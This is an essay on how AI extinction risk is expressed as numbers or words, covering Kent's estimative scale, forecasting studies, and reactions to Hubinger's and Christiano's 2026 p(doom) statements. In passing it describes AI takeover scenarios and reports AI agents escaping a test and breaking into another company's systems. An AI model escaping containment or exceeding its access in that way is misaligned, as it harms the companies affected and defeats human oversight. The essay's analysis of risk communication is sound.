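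In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) judges the quarrel in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. Robbins reports that Pinker dismissed Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points", and awards Pinker a point for the phrase and Alexander one for defending calculation. Robbins gives Alexander's odds as 25 to 30 percent, a third version of his estimate.

Alexander's estimate of one in five is a round figure, so it claims little precision. The objection that it expresses a "mood" is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor had called such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers", and Alexander's reply to that kind of complaint was that a probability is the result of reasoning, formal or informal. His own figure seems to have fallen from one in three in March 2023 to one in five a year later, if he was answering the same question both times. Either an argument or a change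 of mood could have produced those two numbers, so a reader has to look in his essays for the reasons.

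## Words instead of numbers: the 1951 Yugoslavia estimate and later experiments

Anyone who thinks Alexander's 20 percent reflects only a mood could ask people to drop percentages and call AI "risky" or a catastrophe "likely". Isaac King recommended roughly this for general audiences in 2024. American intelligence officers used such words in the early Cold War, and one of them, Sherman Kent, later described what happened when a reader asked what the words meant.

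### A "serious possibility" of invasion

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack that year on Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Moscow, "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed to the wording, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. He wrote in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the answer jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

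Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Each had different odds of an attack in mind, ranging from 20 to 80 percent. This shook him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. It was the 29th estimate in the series, and he wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing on wording that each member understood differently. If each member had written down a number, they would have discovered the disagreement before publishing, even if none of the numbers was right.

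The attack never came. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. The board member at 20 percent would have scored 0.04, Kent 0.42 and the member at 80 percent 0.64. It would take a long series of scores to show who had the best judgment. Nobody can score "serious possibility", and Kent thought this was part of its appeal to writers, who wanted a phrase that seemed to have a definite meaning but spared them responsibility for it.

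Ten years later, a vague phrase may have contributed to the disaster at the Bay of Pigs. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan for Cuban exiles to invade. Among themselves, the chiefs put the chance of toppling Fidel Castro at about 30 percent, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable. If he had seen the 30 percent estimate, he might still have approved the invasion, but he would have known that the chiefs thought it would probably fail.

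### Kent's scale and the "poets"

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meaning of the words. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five levels:

| Phrase | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points either way |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
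| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

On this scale, Kent would have had to call an attack on Yugoslavia "probable", while the board member who put the odds at 20 percent would have had to write "probably not".

They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, and they allowed no adjective in front of it. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI extinction could call it "possible" in this sense and say no more. Kent hoped that a bare "possible" would prompt readers to make contingency plans, provided that writers had not dulled their attention by mentioning many trivial possibilities.

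Some of Kent's colleagues ignored the scale, and a good many laughed at it. Others argued against it. Kent called them "poets" and people like himself "mathematicians". One poet accused him of giving language a bogus precision. The poets also wanted to keep phrases like "may well", which let a writer hint at the odds when the evidence is too thin for "probably". Kent considered this fudging, but he admitted they had one good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully a writer expresses it.

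Kent's scheme also met practical obstacles. Using only five fixed phrases would have made the estimates unbearably repetitive, so drafters used synonyms. They could not tell the general who chaired the final meeting that his handwritten revision broke the rules. Photo interpreters had their own scale, on which "possible" meant roughly what Kent called "probable". A CIA editor later wrote in an introduction to Kent's essay that Kent's efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

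Kent also noticed that his scale could make a warning sound like reassurance. An important event with a 30 percent chance of happening, for example, is "improbable" on his scale. The scale that US intelligence agencies use now has the same flaw. It defines "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 percent, according to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). By that definition, Lina Khan's estimate of 15 percent means she considers an AI catastrophe very unlikely, but few people who heard only those words would guess that she was worried.

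### How people read probability words

Several organizations now publish scales like Kent's, but the scales differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists some of them. "Likely" means 66 to 100 percent to the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60 to 90 percent to NATO. "Very likely" starts at 90 percent for the IPCC but at 80 percent in the American intelligence guidelines. An event with an 85 percent chance is therefore "very likely" in an American intelligence report and "likely" in a climate report.

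The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues studied what numbers people attach to the IPCC's words. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people's numbers seldom matched the panel's definitions, and access to a table of those definitions improved the match only slightly. The ranges that people gave for different words overlapped heavily, and sometimes the order of the words was reversed. People also read words for high probabilities as lower than the panel intended, and words for low probabilities as higher.

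A better scale can reduce the problem. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from evidence about what people already take the words to mean. Readers understood these better than the scales used by the IPCC and by American and British intelligence. The problem also varies by word. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in the same issue as Kent's essay, reported a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and its close equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

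The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that individuals tend to use a probability word consistently but differ widely from each other in what they mean by it. "Likely" might mean at least 50 percent to one person and at least 75 percent to another. Some studies also suggest that people interpret a word according to how common they think the event is. If so, a listener who considers an AI takeover science fiction might take "likely" to mean a much lower probability for a takeover than for rain.

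### What is lost by rounding

Friedman and colleagues measured how much information is lost when forecasters use vague categories. They used data from a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, in which 1,832 people made 888,328 percentage forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They replaced each percentage with the midpoint of a broad category, as if the forecaster had chosen a word instead, and compared the Brier scores before and after.

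Rounding every forecast to one of two values, 25 or 75 percent, gives a reader about as much information as "we believe" or "we doubt", and it made the average score 31 percent worse. Using three categories, like low, moderate and high confidence, made the score 12 percent worse. Using the seven levels of the current American scale made it only 0.7 percent worse.

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding. With two categories, the superforecasters' scores became more than six times as bad on average, partly because their original scores were so close to zero. A forecaster who gives 95 percent to something that then happens scores 0.0025. Rounding to 75 percent raises this to 0.0625, which is 25 times as high but still a good score.

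These results may overstate how well words convey probabilities, because the method assumes that readers take every word to mean the midpoint of its category, and Budescu's work suggests that many readers don't.

Even a seven-level scale is too coarse for many p(doom) figures. Its lowest level, "remote", officially covers 1 to 5 percent, and Friedman and colleagues also put forecasts of zero there. The median AI expert's 3 percent for AI extinction and the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent would both become "remote". Their Brier scores would also differ little. If humanity survives, 3 percent scores 0.0009 and 0.38 percent scores about 0.00001. But the difference matters to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the expected number of deaths is eight times as high at 3 percent.

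The tournament can't show that either of those figures is accurate. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues caution that the data provide no evidence about forecasts several years ahead. Every question also had an answer by the end. Rounding hurt the scores because the forecasters' fine distinctions reflected real knowledge. Events they put at 70 percent tended to happen more often than events they put at 60. Nobody has shown that a person who raises their p(doom) from 10 to 15 percent is drawing on similar knowledge. A listener who hears "15 percent" learns more precisely what the speaker thinks, but the speaker may still be badly wrong.

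### Whether numbers make people reckless

Officials who prefer words often worry that a percentage makes guesswork look scientific. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". If this worry is justified, decision makers would be too willing to act on an estimate given as a number.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges and on people recruited online. Participants read about a proposed operation, such as a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others that there was a 65 percent chance. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported the operation and waiting for more information.

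Numbers made some groups more cautious. Among 199 officials who read only this version of the hostage story, average support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The 1,458 online participants, who read about several kinds of operation, also supported action less when they saw numbers. The other 208 officials read the same range of stories, but their overall support fell by only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. Perhaps "65 percent," unlike "likely," reminds people of the 35 percent chance that the hostages are somewhere else.

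It isn't clear which way this would push people on AI. A number might make them want to hold off on building superintelligence if they see that as the risky operation, or want more evidence before supporting a ban if they see the ban as the risky one.

In another part of the experiment, officials and online participants answered 35 questions about world affairs. Those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who used words, especially if they were poor at the task to begin with. But a later and larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), tested 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries and found much the same overconfidence whether they used percentages or words. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time.

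People can state a probability clearly and still be wrong by more than 30 percentage points. These officials could learn how accurate they were because most of the questions had known answers, such as whether NATO members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Two minutes of training then made them noticeably less overconfident, but nobody can give people that kind of feedback on estimates of extinction.

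### Christiano's "high risk"

Paul Christiano described the risk in words rather than as a number in his opening at the Hinton Lectures, a public series that Geoffrey Hinton hosted in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and run things on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. His statement specified an outcome and a deadline but no numerical probability, whereas most p(doom) figures give only the probability.

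People also tend to call a risk high when it is more than anyone should accept, which isn't the same as its being highly probable. A surgeon might call a 10 percent chance of death high, but nobody would call a 10 percent chance of rain high. A listener who divided the scale into low, medium and high would put Christiano somewhere above 67 percent, while one who thought like the surgeon might guess 10 percent. Someone who remembered that he gave a takeover a 22 percent chance in 2023 couldn't tell whether he had become more worried, because 22 percent is a high risk too.

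Christiano then said that it was hard to say what "high" meant, but that the risk was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would lower the risk by slowing development. His 50 percent was therefore a conditional probability, and his overall estimate was presumably lower.

Some of this was lost in the coverage. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported the "high risk" for Forbes Australia but not the coin flip, so her readers had to guess how high the risk was. Wells included the coin flip, but under a subheading that began "AI will probably kill most of us". That is a stronger claim than the lines he quotes from the first lecture, where Christiano called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover. If that means 80 percent, and the odds of a takeover are even, the chance of both within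 three years would be 40 percent, which is too low for "probably". Christiano also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That could be true at 30 percent, as long as every other cause was less likely.

A week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano directly for the risk over the next six to twelve months. In Toronto, Christiano had called it "meaningful", which could have meant 1 percent. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year, and significantly more than 10 percent if developers went full speed ahead. This is much more precise than "meaningful", but it is still a rough answer that would also fit 5 percent or 15. Constantin (2026) quoted his wording in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, but the headline turned it into a single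 figure.

Listeners can check the two answers against each other, which they could not do if the answers were "high" and "meaningful". A constant risk of about 21 percent a year adds up to roughly 50 percent over three years. This calculation, like the coin flip, assumes that nobody slows down, and 21 percent fits "significantly more than" 10. Christiano also said that much of the risk came after the first year, so his figure for that year could be somewhat lower than 21 percent.

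A headline can include the condition attached to an estimate. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) included "if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps" in its headline and explained in the text that the 10 percent and 50 percent figures covered different periods.

### King's case against numbers

King's objection to numbers was mainly about persuasion. Most people find it strange to put a percentage on such an event, and also strange to hear that AI could kill everyone. King thought that people who heard both ideas at once would link them and reject both. When someone explained the theory behind the number to accelerationists who called it made up, they often rejected probability theory altogether, which moved the discussion away from AI.

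King preferred sentences like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology" for a general audience. He suggested that people who wanted to make percentages normal start with something harmless, such as a 60 percent chance of going to a party tonight. King also pointed out that the world had taken climate change, nuclear war and asteroid impacts seriously without a public argument about subjective probability. Scientists estimated probabilities for these dangers, but King thought they had mostly kept the estimates in academic settings.

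The climate example supports King even though the IPCC attached numbers to its words. Budescu's results suggest that many readers missed the numbers, and the warnings alarmed a lot of people anyway. People can evidently take a danger seriously without knowing the odds. But climate scientists could show people temperature records, and everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Someone who warns about an AI takeover has nothing comparable to show and has to rely largely on the words "it's risky" to persuade people.

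A commenter on King's post objected that "It's risky" invites the reply that every technology is risky and humanity is still here, and saw no way to answer that without probabilities and expected values. King replied that the other person would then have brought up probability first. Letting that happen may be a better way to start the conversation, but the speaker still needs to have a number ready.

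Words can also understate a warning. Another LessWrong user observed that AI safety researchers call the risk "high" when asked, but climate scientists say the same about climate change. Some of those AI researchers think AI will most likely kill them and their children, which a listener would not learn from "high". Asking for their p(doom) usually reveals this.

None of the experiments tests King's claim directly. People who saw percentages in the hostage story felt no less confident in their decisions than those who saw words, so the numbers don't seem to have confused them. But King worried about strange numbers attached to a strange claim, and a hostage rescue is a familiar idea.

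Christiano's "coin flip" avoids part of this problem. It conveys a probability of about 50 percent, and people in the theater could understand it without having an opinion about probability theory. Someone whose estimate is 3 percent has no equally familiar comparison and would have to say "about one in thirty", which is still a number.

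## Evan Hubinger's 10 percent and the public reaction of September 2026

King had worried that people who heard a strange claim and a strange number together would reject both. In September 2026, a very large audience heard such a claim and such a number within hours of each other.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he did not give a probability. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". According to TechSpot (2026), he had joined Anthropic only that July, so outsiders might have wondered how well he knew his colleagues' views.

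Evan Hubinger was in a better position to know, since he led alignment science at Anthropic and still worked there. Within hours he replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. TechSpot reported that he also said the risk from current models was low. He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until one of them is superintelligent.

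Samuel Marks, who led a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, then added his own view. He stressed that he was not speaking for the company, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that the most senior employees tend to be the most worried. The three statements differ in almost every respect that matters to a p(doom):

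| Speaker | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | end of the decade | none given |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | within the next ten years | more than 10% |
| Marks | extinction or something similarly bad | "the next few years" | none given |

Only Hubinger gave a number, and he gave it as his own opinion. In his post, he used "we" only for the belief that AI could kill everyone.

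Axios reported 110 million views for Coxon's post on 9 September. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) gives a figure of over 150 million for the next day. Earlier resignations had drawn far less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI, and about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post on leaving Anthropic.

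The view count is for Coxon's post, which had no percentage in it, so it doesn't show how many people saw Hubinger's reply or whether p(doom) caused the spread. There are also other explanations. Forlini points to the news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test over the summer and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which gave people a concrete example of AI going wrong. Lichtenberg points to public anger about data centers, which a majority had come to oppose earlier in the year.

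Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", a process described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the 150 million views are not evidence for or against Hubinger's estimate.

### How the figure changed in retelling

Several reports combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines later refers to a greater than 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes all three researchers accurately, but its opening sentence says they warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That timeframe is correct for Coxon, but Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to September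 2036.

The earlier deadline makes the claim much more alarming. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean about 4 percent by the end of 2030, and a 10 percent chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22 percent over ten years. The real difference is probably larger, because someone who thinks current models pose little risk would expect most of the danger to come later.

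Other reports misattributed statements. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency, attributed a 10 percent estimate to two Anthropic employees, but only one had given a figure, and he had said more than 10 percent. TechSpot seems to have credited Coxon with Marks's remark about senior staff. The mistake matters because Marks still worked with the senior staff, while Coxon had known Anthropic for about two months and had just left in protest.

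The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) overstated Hubinger's seniority by calling him a "serving executive" and described his statement as "unprompted", although he was replying to Coxon. It also reported that Anthropic was not on a path to finding a plan, but Hubinger had written "not clearly on track", which leaves open that it might be.

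An Axios explainer instead weakened the claim, opening with the statement that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That phrase could also describe Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 percent, and Hubinger's 10 percent is more than a thousand times as high.

Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of AI researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but a 10 percent chance when asked about this happening because humans lost control of AI. Nolan called the second figure close to Hubinger's, but it includes outcomes that people might survive. The survey's two figures are also inconsistent, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome and so can't be more likely to cause it than all the ways combined. A difference of a few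 points between figures like these probably means very little.

*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), a Reuters article about a poll, summarized Hubinger's statement almost accurately in one sentence. The sentence included his name, his employer, the "more than 10 percent" and the ten-year time frame. It was imprecise only about the outcome, which it called an "existential threat to humanity" rather than the death of every human.

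### One in ten in a lab and on an aircraft

Even people who read the exact words could interpret them differently. Axios suggested that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear a safety warning, because almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe.

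The comparison is a good one because it is about the next generation of aircraft, not the plane the passenger is sitting in, which fits Hubinger's view that today's models pose little risk. If anything, it is too mild, since a passenger can refuse to board the new plane, but nobody could opt out of living on a planet with a superintelligence.

But the two interpretations of the number differ less than Axios implies. If Boeing's engineers had no idea whether a new wing would survive a storm, and said "one in ten" only because they had to say something, learning that the number expressed uncertainty would do little to reassure passengers. As Alexander's coin example showed, people can give the same probability whether they know a great deal or almost nothing.

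When an estimate reflects uncertainty, new evidence might move it a long way. A week of wind tunnel tests might move the estimated chance that an untested wing will fail close to zero or up to 50 percent. So a listener who understands Hubinger's figure as an expression of uncertainty has a stronger reason to demand research, but still no reason to accept the risk before the results are in.

Hubinger's wording also suggests he wasn't only saying that nobody knows. "More than 10 percent" sets a minimum, which excludes low estimates such as the superforecasters' 0.38 percent but is consistent with the roughly 80 percent he had once given for existential risk.

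### Whether he should have given a number

Gold's complaint that people mistake such a figure for an expert estimate was about this post. Gold contrasts Hubinger with the epidemiologists in the COVID debates, who could study populations, look at earlier outbreaks and rely on well-tested biology. Hubinger finished college in 2019, and Coxon had spent three years doing AI research at the two companies. Gold doubts that either has the broad knowledge of infrastructure, government and biology that predicting extinction would require. Gold doesn't object to public warnings that leave out made-up numbers, and recommends a response by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who argues that it is irresponsible for technologists to spread this kind of fear.

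Gold is right that nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so people who say the risk is negligible also lack the expertise Gold is asking for. Hubinger's post also said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. He was well qualified to say this without knowing any epidemiology, because it was his job to work on the plan. A reader who ignores the 10 percent still has to consider that admission.

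If Hubinger had followed Gold's advice, his warning might have sounded like Axios' "non-zero chance". Without a number, "AI could kill all humans" is compatible with a chance of one in a million. People could tell from the number that Hubinger meant a far higher chance. Gold could reply that Hubinger should have called the risk "serious", but Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed about what that word meant.

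Whether spreading fear is irresponsible, as Cantrill thinks, depends largely on whether the danger is real. If Hubinger believed the risk was above 10 percent, he would have struggled to justify silence to the people exposed to it. Had he said nothing, they would have had only the word of Coxon, who was leaving, for what Anthropic's staff believed.

The Next Web notes that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, not a measurement, and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. It argues that the figure was news because the person paid to work on the problem was willing to say it under his own name. This is a sensible defense of publishing the number, but it makes the 10 percent evidence only of what Hubinger thinks, and many readers took it for more than that.

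Axios went further, calling the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but saying it would be reckless not to take them seriously, because people inside the companies see models before the public does. This early access is a good reason to listen to employees about what AI will be able to do next year, but a weaker reason to rely on their ten-year forecasts, since an unreleased model may be only months ahead of the public ones.

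*‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) makes the related complaint that nobody has a formula for the odds of an AI apocalypse, and that presenting a hunch as a statistic adds confusion to a debate in which people are already anxious. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the scholarly version of this argument two years earlier. Some people who give such estimates partly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as Axios reported.

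Hubinger did not really disguise his hunch, though. He wrote "I personally think" and gave a very rough figure, with no upper limit. Wright added some of the false certainty himself by reporting that Hubinger "confidently declared" it. Wright's complaint applies better to the public lists, which print the percentage without phrases like "I personally think".

Wright also argues that p(doom) supports a story in which superintelligence is inevitable. In this account, company leaders quote frightening odds, then present themselves as the only people who can be trusted to build the technology. Coxon described Anthropic's reasoning similarly. But Hubinger's post did little to promote that story, because someone who wants the public to believe that only Anthropic can save them would not announce that Anthropic has no plan.

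Shendruk also calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign", and argues that a famous expert's number has only their reputation behind it. Like Tim Tyler in 2009, Shendruk cites the long record of failed doomsday predictions. But Shendruk's main worry is that people arguing about extinction may pay less attention to harms that are already happening and to the companies that profit from them. Shendruk's examples include a self-driving car that struck a child in California, and scammers who used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly a million dollars from an 86-year-old woman. The AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,600 reports of harm or near harm.

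Scammers can do harm without superintelligence, and a government that thought only about extinction would miss them. But people can worry about both, and the polls give little sign that fear of extinction had displaced other concerns. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of September that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. The poll can't rule out that Hubinger's post distracted people from present harms, because it didn't measure how much attention they gave to fraud or car accidents beforehand. The existence of present harms is also not enough to show that Hubinger was wrong to mention a larger one.

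Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown, wrote the angriest response, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He read the posts as a company's employees announcing that they were building a weapon of mass destruction, probably could not prevent it from going off by accident, and had no interest in stopping their work.

Newport thought Hubinger probably meant a narrow type of system, like the agents behind the summer's hacking incidents. These agents have hacking tools and a language model without its usual safeguards. They face few limits on what they can do and run for days without supervision. He argued that companies could stop developing such agents and lose almost no revenue. He doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

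A threat normally involves harm that the speaker intends or is willing to cause, whereas Hubinger was describing a harm he works to prevent. Neither he nor Marks wrote that they had no interest in stopping. Marks explained that companies keep going because they face commercial pressure and fear less responsible competitors. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down together. Newport also seems to have misjudged Hubinger's worry. Hubinger had said that current models pose little risk and that his concern was future superintelligence, so giving up one type of present-day agent would not have addressed it.

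Part of Newport's objection still holds. With a little over eight billion people alive, a 10 percent chance of killing everyone comes to more than 800 million expected deaths. People who might die are entitled to ask why anyone who believes this keeps building AI, and the builders' intentions make little difference to them. Hubinger's number made that question much harder to avoid than saying "AI could be dangerous" would have.

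Forlini had a different objection, that the warnings were too vague to act on. Coxon named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and published no documents showing negligence. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called his post "vagueposting" and thought the fear it caused would lead to terrible policy. Hubinger's percentage did not help, since a regulator can't tell from "more than 10 percent" which experiment to stop. Forlini still thought the public needed to hear from credible insiders. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, and his speaking without details might encourage colleagues who couldn't or wouldn't publish evidence to speak too.

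### What the polls measured

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

The wider public's reaction is harder to establish, but Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, less than a week after Hubinger's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Another 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent moderate, so 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk.

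These answers show how widespread the worry was, but they can't be compared with Hubinger's estimate. On Kent's scale, "almost certain" means about 93 percent. A respondent who agreed with Hubinger exactly might have chosen "moderate" because 10 percent is a fairly low probability, or "significant" because everyone would die. The word "could" also complicates the comparison, since a person can be almost certain that something could happen without expecting it to.

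Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, also overstates the poll's findings. The question was about risk, not fear, and the respondents form a majority only if those who saw a moderate risk are included.

Many Americans believed in the danger before they could have heard of Coxon. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A YouGov survey for Yahoo in October 2025 had already found widespread fear that AI might one day destroy humanity, according to Android Central.

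Wording and deadlines also make a large difference in polls. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and estimated that 9 percent of the public thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, the period Hubinger used. The estimate was 22 percent for fifty years. The Politico question had no such deadline, so the difference between the two polls doesn't show how much opinion has changed.

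The Reuters/Ipsos poll is more useful because it repeated a question from August. The share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 to 39 percent by 20 September, the highest since the series began in March. The increase was small for a poll taken after one of the most widely seen warnings about AI ever posted, and it could be due to chance because the margin of error was 3 points. Yet *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* reports that 69 percent of respondents had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Quinnipiac also found little change since March in opinions on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives.

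People can start to worry about extinction without changing their view of AI's effect on daily life, so these polls could have missed a real shift. Quinnipiac did ask about survival, and 73 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten it. But "concerned", like Christiano's "high risk", can reflect how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

Concern has also grown among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent among liberals, and went from 45 percent to 44 percent among conservatives. Most of the rise may have happened before September, but the gap suggests that people's politics now affect how they hear such a warning, which they hardly seemed to do in 2023.

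King's fear that people would dismiss the whole subject doesn't seem to have come true. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, and 26 percent thought they were marketing their products. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it. But these results followed months of news about escaped agents, data centers and jobs, and none isolates the effect of Hubinger's number.

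Researchers could test the effect of the percentage by showing half of a group Hubinger's post and the other half the same post without the sentence that contains it, then asking everyone how likely they think extinction is. The 10 percent figure might reassure some people, such as the 17 percent who answered "almost certain."

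## Whether speakers state the number they believe: Hinton, Hubinger and the labs

The dispute over Hubinger's post was partly about whether people at AI companies mean what they say. Cal Newport thought the industry was spreading fear for its own benefit, while Jacob Coxon claimed that its leaders were more afraid than they admitted. They can hardly both be right about the same person, but both doubted that insiders were telling the public what they believed.

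A speaker may shade a public estimate, meaning they change the number because of its effect on listeners. A public estimate may also differ from a private one because the speaker adjusted it toward other people's opinions, or because the two are answers to different questions. Neither of these is dishonest, but an outsider can easily mistake either for shading.

### Hinton's two figures

In a June 2024 question session with the research group METR, Geoffrey Hinton said he actually thought the existential threat was more than 50 percent. "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less," he said. He considered 10 to 20 percent plausible after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

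Hinton's higher figure is his independent impression, based only on his own reasoning. The lower one is his all-things-considered estimate, which also gives weight to what others think. Similarly, a doctor who reads a scan as cancer should become less confident when she learns that four good colleagues read it as harmless, even though she sees nothing new in the scan.

Hinton's adjustment was very large. If he took a weighted average, his own impression of 50 percent could have had a weight of at most 40 percent. That weight would produce 20 percent, the top of his range, only if everyone else he knows puts the risk at zero. If they put it higher, or if he was aiming for 10 percent, his own view counted for less. The 10 to 20 percent often quoted as a Nobel laureate's judgment is therefore mostly based on the views of his acquaintances.

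Hinton explained on video that he doesn't say 50 percent because other people might be right. "I don't say that" could be taken as an admission that he shades his estimate, but he didn't say he was avoiding 50 percent because it would sound bad. If he would use 10 to 20 percent to make his own decisions, then that is what he believes, all things considered.

Hinton's later statements make this harder to judge. In 2025 he said he agreed with Elon Musk that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems "will take over", according to TechSpot. In September 2026, when a BBC interviewer asked about Hubinger's estimate, Hinton called 10 percent "not unreasonable", as Harford reported. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), he added that 1 percent would be silly and that he now expected the danger within perhaps ten years, having once thought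 it was 30 to 50 years away. The next month he told The Guardian there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction in the next few decades. So he has used the same range for an existential threat, a takeover and extinction, although people could survive the first two.

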